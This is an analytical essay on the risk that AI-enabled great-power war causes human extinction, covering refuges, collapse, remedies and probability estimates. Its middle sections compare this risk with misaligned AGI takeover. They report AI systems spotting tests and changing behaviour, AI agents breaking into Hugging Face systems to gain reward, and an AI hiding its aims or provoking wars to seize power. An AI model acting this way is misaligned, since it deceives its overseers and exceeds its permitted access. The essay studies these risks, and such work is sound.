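Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, have studied which countries might survive a global catastrophe with a working society. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020), they compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. They scored each on its location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, New Zealand a close second and Iceland third, with the others well behind.

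They later looked for islands that could feed themselves through a severe nuclear winter. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (2023) names the same three countries, plus Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands. In a separate paper, Wilson, Marnie Prickett and Boyd calculated that the food New Zealand normally exports contains nearly four times as much energy as its people eat. In a severe nuclear winter, the food production normally exported would still provide about one and a half times the energy they need.

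The overlap between the two lists suggests that people who survived one of these disasters would be more likely to survive the other, so a calculation that treated the disasters as independent would underestimate the chance of surviving both. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland have about 33 million people in total. If only those countries survived, and they lost nine-tenths of their people, more than three million would remain.

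However, Boyd and Wilson warn that even with enough food, New Zealand's society could break down quickly without trade, because the country depends on imported fuel and spare parts. Its only oil refinery closed in 2022. Without diesel, farmers would struggle to bring in the harvest or get it to the towns.

Enemies might also attack Australia, Iceland and New Zealand. Australia hosts important American intelligence and communications sites, and Iceland belongs to NATO. A government fighting an ordinary war would have little reason to bomb New Zealand's farms, although it might want to stop a rival's ally from recovering before it did. But a government that wanted to exterminate humanity would make all three countries high-priority targets.

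### How few people would be enough

Vermeer suggests in Scientific American that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Biologists sometimes use a rule of thumb with much lower numbers, proposed by the geneticist Ian Franklin in 1980: about 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and about 500 to preserve a species' ability to adapt in the long term. The total population has to be larger, since it also includes children and adults who will have no more children.

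Some human populations have started with even fewer. In 1790, mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* and the Tahitians with them settled on Pitcairn Island in the South Pacific. There were fewer than thirty of them, and most of the men soon died, many of them murdered. Even so, the population had grown to 193 by 1856. But the Polynesians who had lived on the island centuries earlier were gone by the time the mutineers arrived. Archaeologists think they had depended on trade with a larger island, and that this trade ended. A small settlement's survival can depend more on food, tools and luck than on its genes.

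The number of separate groups matters as much as the total number of survivors. Suppose 830,000 people survive in 8,300 groups of 100, and each group independently has a 99.9% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is about one in 4,000. If instead 8,300 people survive in 83 such groups, the chance of extinction is about 92%.

If all the groups of survivors faced the same cold or disease, their chances of dying out would be linked. If one cause has a 10% chance of killing every group, having thousands of groups doesn't reduce that chance. The best protection is to have groups that live in different ways, such as fishers in the tropics and herders in the mountains, because one cause is less likely to kill them all.

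### Collapse and recovery

Most survivors of a world war would know how to live only in a society with shops, electricity and doctors. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez assessed whether humanity would die out in the decades after such a society collapsed. She did not assess how likely the collapse was.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction, in Rodriguez's judgement |
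|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | About 800 million | Damaged infrastructure and a severe change in climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | About 800,000 | Extensive damage and a temporary extreme change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez's argument depends on the food and other supplies that the dead would leave behind. After a period of hoarding and violence, the survivors could live on these supplies for between one and ten years while they learned to farm, fish and hunt. Not everyone would have to succeed. In the mildest case, she expected tens of millions to keep feeding themselves in these ways after the supplies ran out.

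History partly supports this optimism. Our species lived for most of its 300,000 years without farming, and people in several parts of the world later invented it independently. The survivors would have advantages that early farmers lacked, including domesticated crops, metal tools and books. But wild animals are now scarce in many places, and people who had never farmed would have few harvests to learn from before their supplies ran out. In a nuclear winter, even experienced farmers might fail for several years.

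Rodriguez's ratings are informed judgements, because nobody has observed a collapse of this kind. "Fairly unlikely" could also cover a wide range of probabilities. Even a one in twenty chance that the last 800,000 people died out would add a lot to the risk of extinction from a war that severe.

At a growth rate of 1% a year, a surviving population of 830,000 would take about 930 years to return to 8.3 billion. At 0.1% a year, still faster than the average for most of history, it would take about 9,200 years. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, RAND points out that a small surviving population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe", such as a giant volcanic eruption. Humanity's ancestors survived eruptions and ice ages with far smaller populations than today's, but they already knew how to live without industry.

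A population could also survive without ever rebuilding an industrial society. People have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, so survivors might find it harder to industrialise again. But they could salvage metal from the ruins, and they would know that engines and vaccines were possible. Failure to rebuild would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, but not extinction.

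### Wars with and without the aim of extermination

If great powers fought to win rather than to exterminate, the evidence suggests that between hundreds of millions and several billion people would die, mostly from hunger. Several engineered diseases released in the same war might kill 90% or even 99% of people, but this would require pathogens that nobody is known to have. Humanity could then become extinct only if every surviving group died out, or if somebody had released something that spread to places nobody had attacked, such as a mirror bacterium. The collapse of society is therefore a more realistic path to unintended extinction than the fighting itself. Collapse would probably cause extinction only with further bad luck, such as a second catastrophe before the survivors had learned to feed themselves.

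Even a war of extermination would not necessarily threaten the whole species, because great powers willing to commit genocide against one another could still have no reason to attack other countries. The United States, China and Russia have about 1.9 billion people between them. If all of them died, about 6.4 billion people would remain, before counting deaths elsewhere from famine, fallout and disease.

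Someone trying to kill everyone would have to attack neutral countries and allies as well as the enemy. They could keep some weapons back for the survivors, release new diseases at intervals or produce warming gases for years. They would also have to find isolated groups and continue after their own cities, power stations and armies had stopped working. AI could make the greatest difference at that stage, because machines that could maintain themselves and follow old orders would not need a living government.

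## How this differs from extinction by misaligned AGI

Machines that kept killing after their government had been destroyed would be about as dangerous to the survivors as a misaligned AGI. But they would still be carrying out human orders, whereas a misaligned AGI would be pursuing goals that nobody meant to give it. Although both routes could end in extinction, people would have different opportunities to stop them.

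| | War between great powers whose AI obeys them | Misaligned AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Who intends the killing | Leaders intend to kill enemies, but hardly any would intend extinction | Perhaps nobody, if people die as a side effect of the AI's other aims |
| Who wants people alive afterwards | Every government, at least for its own population | Possibly nobody with any power |
| Whether deterrence or surrender can stop it | Often | Only while people can still harm the AI or offer it something |
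| Warning | Usually months or years of tension, then perhaps minutes before an attack | Perhaps only small incidents, since the AI would have reason to hide its aims |
| Killing after victory | Usually stops | Might continue, or only then begin |
| What survivors could rebuild | Anything, given enough people and time | Only what the AI allowed |

### Motives, surrender and warning

Leaders who bomb a city want to kill or terrify the people in it, whereas a misaligned AGI might kill people without any hostility. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) repeats Stephen Hawking's comparison of such an AGI to someone who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill for a hydroelectric project.

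The AGI would first need a reason to take power. The usual argument is that it would have one because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the AGI off. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defends this argument but says that establishing it would take extensive experimental evidence. The paper suggests that an AI might be less drawn to power if its goals were limited in time and space, or if it acted on learned habits instead of planning ahead.

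Even a cruel victor in a war wants some people alive, but an AGI whose machines could run without people would not need anyone. However, Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that sparing humanity would probably delay such an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even slight concern for people might therefore save them, unless several AIs were racing one another or the AI neglected such a small priority. *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an AI might still have a motive to kill people, because survivors might build a rival superintelligence and killing them could be easier than watching them forever. A conqueror may also fear rebellion, but not from the whole human race.

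Japan could stop the bombing of its cities in 1945 by surrendering, because the United States wanted a surrender. People could bargain with a misaligned AGI while it depended on power stations and chip factories that they controlled. If it no longer needed those facilities, people would have nothing to threaten it with or offer it, and it would have no reason to keep a promise to them.

A misaligned AI could also be harder to see coming than a war. Rendall and colleagues report that leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour. But people may get some warning from systems that are not yet good at hiding their misalignment. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the break-in as evidence that AI systems already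 knowingly break rules to get a reward.

Conditions would improve over time for the survivors of a war, because soot falls out of the sky, epidemics run out of people to infect, and fields can recover. Under a misaligned AGI, conditions could get worse for survivors. Redwood Research thinks that growing machine industry could kill people who had lived through the takeover, for instance by boiling the oceans. If the AI spared them, they would still have no say over the future, which would be an existential catastrophe without extinction.

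### Why solving alignment would not prevent a war

An aligned AI serves the goals of particular people, whom Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the alignment target. If the target is one government, the AI gives weight to other people only if that government does. Perfectly aligned American and Chinese military AIs would therefore fight on opposite sides of a war between the two countries, and their alignment would make them more effective weapons.

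Misalignment gives some protection against misuse, because a government cannot carry out a long plan of conquest with an AI that keeps pursuing its own aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that work on alignment may reduce the risk of an AI takeover while increasing the risk that people use AI to cause a catastrophe. This argument is strongest for plans that need AGI and weaker for nuclear war, which great powers could fight without AI.

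In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The method works whether those people want a polite assistant or a ruthless staff officer. Researchers at Anthropic acknowledged that their "constitutional AI" method, in which a model learns from another model's judgements instead of people's, would make harmful systems easier to train. A government that has a model's weights can also remove the developer's safeguards with a small amount of further training.

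It also matters whether an AI's goals change when its commanders' goals do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an AI statically aligned if its goals match its owners' now, and dynamically aligned if they would still match after the owners changed their minds. A statically aligned weapon might go on fighting after its government surrendered. A dynamically aligned one would stop, but it would also be more useful for a long campaign of conquest, because its commanders could keep adjusting the plan.

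Misuse is not inevitable. An AI aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally would not help one country exterminate another, but it would be hard to get states to build one. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests, and they think AI that does not seek power may lose influence to AI that does.

### Whether a well-aligned AI would refuse

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as we may want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. The argument is mainly about coups, since a small group with a superintelligence could overpower its own country, but the same principles could also make a superintelligence refuse an order to exterminate foreigners.

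Such an AI would be a safeguard, and it could do more than a single reluctant officer could, because every copy would refuse. But it would have to refuse the right orders. An AI that refused only illegal orders might have carried out the American war plan of 1961, because that plan was official policy. Its government would also have to tolerate an army that might disobey, even when it was losing a war.

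### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over who should set limits on military AI. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, on classified networks and wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current AI was not reliable enough to control them.

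Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use, but that the law and military policy, not a private supplier, should set the limits. This argument has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a company's executives. The officials also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it included similar limits. Anthropic sued, and by April two courts had ruled differently on whether to suspend the government's measures while the cases continued.

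The dispute was over a company's terms of use, so it is not evidence of what would happen if an AI itself refused an order. But it suggests a government may punish a supplier for imposing limits and turn to another. The pressure on suppliers would presumably be greater in a war with a great power. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons also concerned their reliability. Better alignment could remove that reason for holding back by making the weapons reliably do what their commanders want.

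### Whether AI would help states bargain

AI might also keep the peace without refusing anything. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could help monitor arms agreements, correct leaders' misperceptions and let countries make binding commitments. An AI adviser that served a leader's real interests would advise against most wars, since both sides could usually do better by making a deal.

An AI adviser loyal to a declining state might recommend attacking at once. Advice from one country's AI would also not reassure the other country, which could not easily tell whether the AI was mediating honestly or bargaining cleverly for its own side.

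### War between people and AIs

Some dangers belong partly to both categories. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's theory to a conflict between people and AIs roughly as powerful as humans. Goldstein classes this conflict as a misalignment risk because the AIs would be fighting for their own goals. It could start as a civil war, and the AIs would not need a government to fight it.

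Goldstein thinks that people and AIs would find it unusually hard to negotiate peace. They would probably disagree about who would win, because nobody has fought such a war and AI abilities are hard to measure. The AIs' power might also grow quickly, so people could not trust them to keep a bargain. Some compromises would also shift the balance of power. If the AIs accepted an off-switch, for example, they would become weaker and could expect worse terms in the next negotiation.

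Once a war had started, humans and AIs would also struggle to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies can build that confidence around boundaries that both recognise, such as borders or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no territory, cities or civilians to protect in return, and their datacentres may stand inside human cities.

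The United States and China have many such lines that they could choose not to cross, since each has cities that the other could destroy. They fought each other in Korea without attacking each other's homelands. Goldstein's proposed remedies, such as giving AIs legal rights or their own territory in a place like Antarctica, would do little about a war between the two countries.

He also acknowledges that his analysis would not apply to AIs vastly stronger than people, because such AIs would have no need to bargain.

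### Mixed cases and double counting

A misaligned AI could also use a war between states for its own ends. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion by Lukas Gloor, a researcher on long-term risks, that a superintelligence could send copies of its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Those governments might believe they controlled it. An AI could also forge evidence of an attack, or carry one out and let a rival state take the blame. Leaders would then order the missile launches themselves in a war the AI had planned.

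A war could also lead to the loss of control of AI. For example, a government that is losing might put an AI in charge of its weapons factories before anyone has tested it properly, and the AI might later kill everyone in pursuit of its own goals. In that case, the misaligned AI would cause the extinction, and the war would be a risk factor in Ord's sense.

We can classify such cases by asking whether everyone would still have died if all the AI systems had obeyed their owners, and whether everyone would still have died if the great powers had stayed at peace.

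| | Everyone would still have died in peacetime | People would have survived in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone would still have died with obedient AI** | Either cause was enough | War: for example, machines carry out a dead government's orders |
| **People would have survived with obedient AI** | Misalignment: for example, the AIs win Goldstein's war | Both causes were needed: for example, a wartime government deploys an untested AI |

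A war that an AI provoked goes in the bottom right if the AI needed the war to kill everyone, and in the bottom left if it would have found another way. Even if there were someone left to investigate, they might not be able to tell which was true.

If people add the risk from war to the risk from misalignment without subtracting the overlap, they will count some extinctions twice. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 possible futures end in extinction: 3 through war alone, 3 through misalignment alone and 4 because of both, where both were needed. A researcher who studied war would count 7, and so would one who studied misalignment. Adding their results would give 14 instead of 10.

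The overlap also affects how much each remedy helps. In this example, preventing war would save 7 futures, and solving alignment would then save only 3 more. But if either cause alone had been enough for extinction in the 4 mixed futures, preventing war would save only 3, and solving alignment as well would save the other 7.

The same problem can arise in surveys. The definition of war in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey requires that people deliberately caused the catastrophe and that AI developments were necessary for it. A war provoked by a misaligned AI could fit both this definition and one of the survey's takeover scenarios, so two researchers imagining the same events might have put them in different categories.

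### Remedies that help against both

Slowing the race to superintelligence would reduce both dangers. Rivals would have less reason to attack, and engineers would have more time to test each system. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two dangers have a common source. A country could gain a decisive military advantage only if its AI improved very suddenly, since rivals could catch up with or stop a gradual advance. But a sudden improvement would also leave the least time to make sure the AI was under control.

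Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should want mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. They illustrate this with a game in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table reverses the last two numbers, which would make restraint the best choice even against a rival that was racing.) With these values, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

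This conclusion depends on how bad it would be to fall behind. The table keeps the same values for mutual restraint and for racing alone, but changes the other two.

| Value of holding back while the rival races | Value to each state of a race | Confidence in the rival's restraint that a state needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11% |
| −90 | 1 | 92% |
| −90 | −80 | 56% |

A government that expects to be subjugated if it falls behind would need very good inspections before it agreed not to race, unless it thought a race would be nearly as bad as subjugation. Publicising the dangers of a race could therefore make an agreement easier to reach.

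The same inspections would help against both war and misaligned AGI. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI, because at present it would need enormous datacentres. They warn that this could change if developers learned to spread the work over many sites or do it with much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so verification may be only a temporary solution.

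Biological defences also help in both cases, since a respirator works whether a government or a misaligned AI released the virus. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that defensive technology can keep up, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Their argument seems to apply more to vaccines than to respirators. But a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a government to find another way to kill the people these defences protected.

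Sharing alignment research would mostly help against loss of control. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They compare such sharing to the United States telling the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, locks that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks made an arsenal safer without making it more powerful, whereas alignment methods might also give a rival more capable weapons. Sharing methods for detecting deception or shutting down a system would probably carry less of this risk than sharing methods for making an AI more useful to its commanders.

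### Remedies that trade one risk for the other

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about misaligned AI. They compare four strategies, using their own judgement to rate how much of each danger remains.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt dangerous AI work, then use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
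| The US government races to control advanced AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Misuse" here means harm by terrorists and other rogue actors, since war has its own column. The option in the top row looks best, but Barnett and Scher acknowledge it would be difficult to implement.

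Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to make AI safe. With a year's advantage, the United States could spend six months testing its AI and still stay ahead. The lead might also end great-power war, since nobody could challenge the winner. But rivals would have strong reason to attack before the lead became decisive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if China can steal the results of the American project, the lead will disappear, and if China cannot, it may attack instead. The lead would also help safety only if the United States used it for that purpose, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would.

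Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, governments would sabotage rivals' dangerous AI projects. This would slow those projects, which explains why Barnett and Scher rate loss of control as less likely under this strategy than in an American race to build advanced AI. But each act of sabotage could start a war. The strategy requires projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists out, yet open enough for rival governments to see and damage them. A government that lost its main datacentre might rebuild in secret and in a hurry, which would increase the risks of both war and loss of control.

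If developers let anyone download the best models, no state can easily gain a monopoly, so others have less reason to start a preventive war. Independent researchers can also study the models for signs of misalignment. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this the form of release most open to catastrophic misuse, because users can reverse a model's safety training. Developers also could not recall a model that turned out to be dangerous. Wide release therefore seems a worse choice as models become more powerful.

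Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such complacency makes preventive war less likely, but it also makes leaders less careful about losing control of AI. Warning governments could therefore make them more careful but also more likely to start a war. A warning that AI may escape everyone's control gives rivals a reason to cooperate, but if leaders hear only that the winner will rule the world, they have a reason to race or attack.

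### Which danger is greater

Barnett and Scher think that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control, which would probably cause extinction. In their view, developers don't understand how their systems work and can't reliably steer them. If that is right, preventing war would not be enough, because whichever country won the race would lose control of what it had built. They still treat war as a serious danger in its own right.

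A misaligned AGI is more likely than a government to meet two of RAND's conditions for extinction, the aim of killing everyone and the ability to keep going after society has collapsed. This is also a strong reason to consider misalignment the greater extinction risk, and it has little to do with how hard alignment is.

Others give human use of AI at least as much weight as misalignment. The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that anyone with a near-monopoly on aligned AGI would have far more power than any current technology provides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat both misuse and AI takeover as severe risks. In Martin's rough scoring, the 60 Second War is about as plausible as a standard story of AI takeover.

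People have started many wars and committed many genocides, whereas the idea of an AI takeover rests on theory, experiments and small incidents. A narrow program that finds submarines or designs pathogens could also make a war deadlier without the ability to plan, deceive or escape that a takeover would require. These dangers could therefore arrive before AGI, and they would remain even if alignment turned out to be easy.

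The case that AI could contribute to a terrible war is stronger than the case that such a war would kill everyone. Ordinary nuclear weapons and drones would probably leave survivors, and an AI powerful enough to invent self-copying machines might escape human control first. Human use of AI could still be a greater extinction risk than misaligned AI if AI that powerful usually obeyed its owners, or if a much less capable system could help someone build a weapon that spread to every refuge on its own.

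## Estimates of the probability

Estimates of the risk of extinction through war range from practically zero to several percent. Much of the difference arises because some researchers estimated the chance of extinction and others the chance of any existential catastrophe. The oldest method starts from the record of past wars.

### How often great powers fight

Before the twentieth century, great powers fought about two major wars with one another per century. Leaving out the Korean War, they fought none between 1945 and 2022. If the risk had stayed at 2% a year, the chance of this would have been 0.98⁷⁷, or 21%, which would make the long peace lucky but not astonishing.

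Steven Pinker reached a very different answer in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), in a passage that *I'm interviewing Bear Braumoeller about Only the Dead* quotes. Based on the great-power wars of 1495 to 1945, he put the chance of a 65-year stretch with only one such war, in Korea, at one in a thousand. If wars break out at random, his result implies about fourteen wars a century rather than two. The two calculations therefore seem to differ mainly in which wars they count. Great powers clearly fight each other less often than they used to, but wars on the scale of the World Wars were always rare, so several decades without one are only weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

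### Whether war has declined

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the peace since 1945 is unusual enough to show that something changed. The data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began about every two years. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the sizes follow a power law:

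share of wars with at least x deaths ∝ x^(−0.53)

Each tenfold rise in deaths therefore cuts the number of wars by only about 70%. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates how strange such distributions are with an example. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

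Clauset called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. To test whether chance could explain the drop, Clauset kept the dates of all 95 wars and repeatedly drew their sizes at random from the whole record. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a period at least as long and peaceful as the one after 1940. At the present rate of large wars, this relative peace would have to last roughly another century to be statistically convincing evidence of a change.

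This is a weak test, as Clauset acknowledges, because there have been so few large wars. It rules out a dramatic fall in the risk since 1945 but not a moderate one.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller also found no long-term decline in how often wars happen or how deadly they become, although states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War ended. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he calculated that if people go on fighting 50 wars a century, there is a 13% chance that one of them will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle.

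Braumoeller and Clauset both used the Correlates of War data, which are seriously incomplete before 1920. Until then, the data include a country only if it had diplomatic missions with both Britain and France, so they begin in 1816 with just 23 states, nearly all European. Europe was unusually peaceful at that time because the Napoleonic Wars had just ended. Comparing Europe in that period with the whole world after 1945 could hide a real decline in war. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) used methods designed for such uneven data and did find changes in the pattern of war, including around the World Wars and towards the end of the Cold War.

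In 2022, Stephen Clare, a researcher on great-power conflict, estimated a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2100. He reached this figure by giving 35% credence to the view that the risk of such a war had not changed and 65% to the view that it had fallen by four-fifths. Five members of a forecasting group discussed his estimate and settled on 23.5%, and Clare later lowered his own to about 35%.

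### Whether the curve reaches extinction

Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, which killed about 16.6 million soldiers. A war that killed all 8.3 billion people alive would be 500 times as deadly. If the model's power law held that far, about one in 27 wars at least as deadly as the Second World War would kill everyone, a risk of roughly 2% a century.

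Braumoeller's figures give each war a 3 in 10,000 chance of at least 8 billion battle deaths, as *Can a war cause human extinction?* recounts. Clare doubled this to allow for civilian deaths and combined it with his two views about the risk of war:

| | Risk of war unchanged | Risk of war lower since 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Clare's credence | 35% | 65% |
| Wars expected in 77 years | 38.5 | 7.7 |
| Chance that each one kills everyone | 0.06% | 0.03% |
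| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 2.3% | 0.2% |

The weighted average is just under 1%. More than four-fifths of it comes from the view that Clare considered less likely.

Clare and Rani Martin then examined whether the curve can be trusted for wars large enough to cause extinction. They found seven studies that fitted a power law to war deaths, with slightly different slopes. Depending on the slope, about 1% to 11% of wars that reach the size of the Second World War would go on to cause extinction. Only two of the studies tried other curves, and both found some that fitted the data equally well. The power law must also fail at some size, because no war can kill more people than exist, but the data don't show where.

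The curve relating the size of wars to their frequency might stop holding well before wars are large enough to cause extinction. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the largest wars are already rarer than the curve predicts, perhaps because public pressure to stop grows as more people are drawn in, or because governments can manage only so many allies and fronts. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours objected that nobody would keep fighting after 90% of the population had died.

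Clare and his co-author replied that technology no longer sets an obvious limit on how many people a war could kill. Nineteenth-century armies could not have killed everyone however long they fought, but engineered pathogens or autonomous weapons might. This answers Koehler well, because a disease can keep killing after the fighting stops. It shows that a larger war is possible, but not that one is as likely as the curve implies. Isolated groups of people might survive such a war, which is a good reason to expect the curve to fall steeply near the point of extinction.

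Estimates based on past wars depend heavily on the statistical distribution used. The analysis behind *Can a war cause human extinction?* fitted 111 types of distribution to the deadliest tenth of years. A power law gave a 1 in 8,200 chance of extinction through war each year, while the preferred estimate was 1 in 15 trillion. The lower figure is reasonable only for someone almost certain that the power law is wrong, because even 1% credence in the power law would raise the risk to about 1 in 820,000 a year. The record of past wars is useful for estimating the chance of another world war, but it provides almost no evidence about the chance that such a war would kill everyone.

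### Surveys and forecasts

Expert surveys don't require choosing a curve, but they rely on the experts' intuition instead. The 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate the probability that each scenario was responsible. The median estimates for war and the other four named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, while the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more. Respondents also rated their confidence in their answers from 0 (random guesses) to 6 (certainty), and the median rating was 2.

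These percentages assume that an AI catastrophe happens. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which drew on the unpublished full results, reports that the same people gave a median estimate of about 10% for the chance of such a catastrophe, with answers from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe through AI-driven war. This is a rough estimate, because the people who worried most about war may not have been the ones who expected a catastrophe.

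Larger surveys of AI researchers don't estimate the risk from war separately. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other respondents gave a median chance of 10% that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The risk from war can't be found by subtracting the second figure from the first, because the second is larger, even though it covers only some of the ways AI could cause that outcome.

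Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who later regretted taking part in Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it didn't specify how extinction would happen. Grace replied that it was still worth knowing whether most AI researchers were concerned. Many may also be judging arguments they have never heard. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual argument for why an AI would seek power.

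In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put the chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%. He attributed 11 percentage points of this to AI takeover and 9 to other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. By "most" he meant more than half, so the 9% includes outcomes in which almost four billion people survive. He warned that his numbers had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

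In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe over the following century at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 6 overall. He also guessed that about a tenth of the total risk would disappear if great powers knew they would never fight each other. A tenth of one-sixth is about 1.7%, which is far more than his figure for nuclear war because it includes the ways a war could worsen other risks. His figure for pandemics is disputed. *Critical Review of The Precipice* first examines whether any pathogen could kill enough people to cause extinction.

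The most systematic forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, debated for months and were rewarded for good arguments. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The medians were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
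| Nuclear war kills at least a tenth of humanity | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction through an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Extinction through AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The debate hardly brought the groups' estimates closer together. Superforecasters have been accurate on questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody knows whether their skill extends to events eighty years away. The specialists know more about each danger, but people who already fear a danger may be more likely to specialise in it.

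Newer forecasts mostly concern war itself. In 2024, the same institute reported that the median nuclear expert gave a 5% chance to a nuclear catastrophe killing more than ten million people by 2045, compared with 1% for superforecasters. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published a survey of more than 350 strategists in February 2025 in which about 40% expected another world war within ten years. That figure is the share of strategists who expected a war and can't be read as a probability, because if all of them had thought the chance was 45%, none would have expected one.

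### Taking the 2023 model apart

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in a 2023 essay contest, tried to cover every kind of AI catastrophe in a single model. It estimates that if AGI arrives by 2070, an existential catastrophe is about as likely to come from AI that people control (a 6.0% chance) as from loss of control (5.7%).

The model begins with forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. In May 2023 its users gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100. They gave a 46% chance that such a catastrophe, if it happened, would be caused by an "artificial intelligence failure-mode". Multiplying these gives about 17%. The model then divides by 65%, its estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070, to get a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe in a world with AGI.

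Next, the model imagines sixteen kinds of future, which differ in how intense the competition is, how fast AI advances, whether one system dominates and whether AI is aligned. Each has an assumed probability, an assumed share of catastrophes due to loss of control and an assumed chance that humanity never recovers. Averaging over all sixteen gives:

| | Loss of control | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
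| Share of AI catastrophes | 35% | 65% |
| Chance of a catastrophe (share × 26%) | 9.1% | 16.9% |
| Chance that humanity never recovers from it | 63% | 35% |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% |

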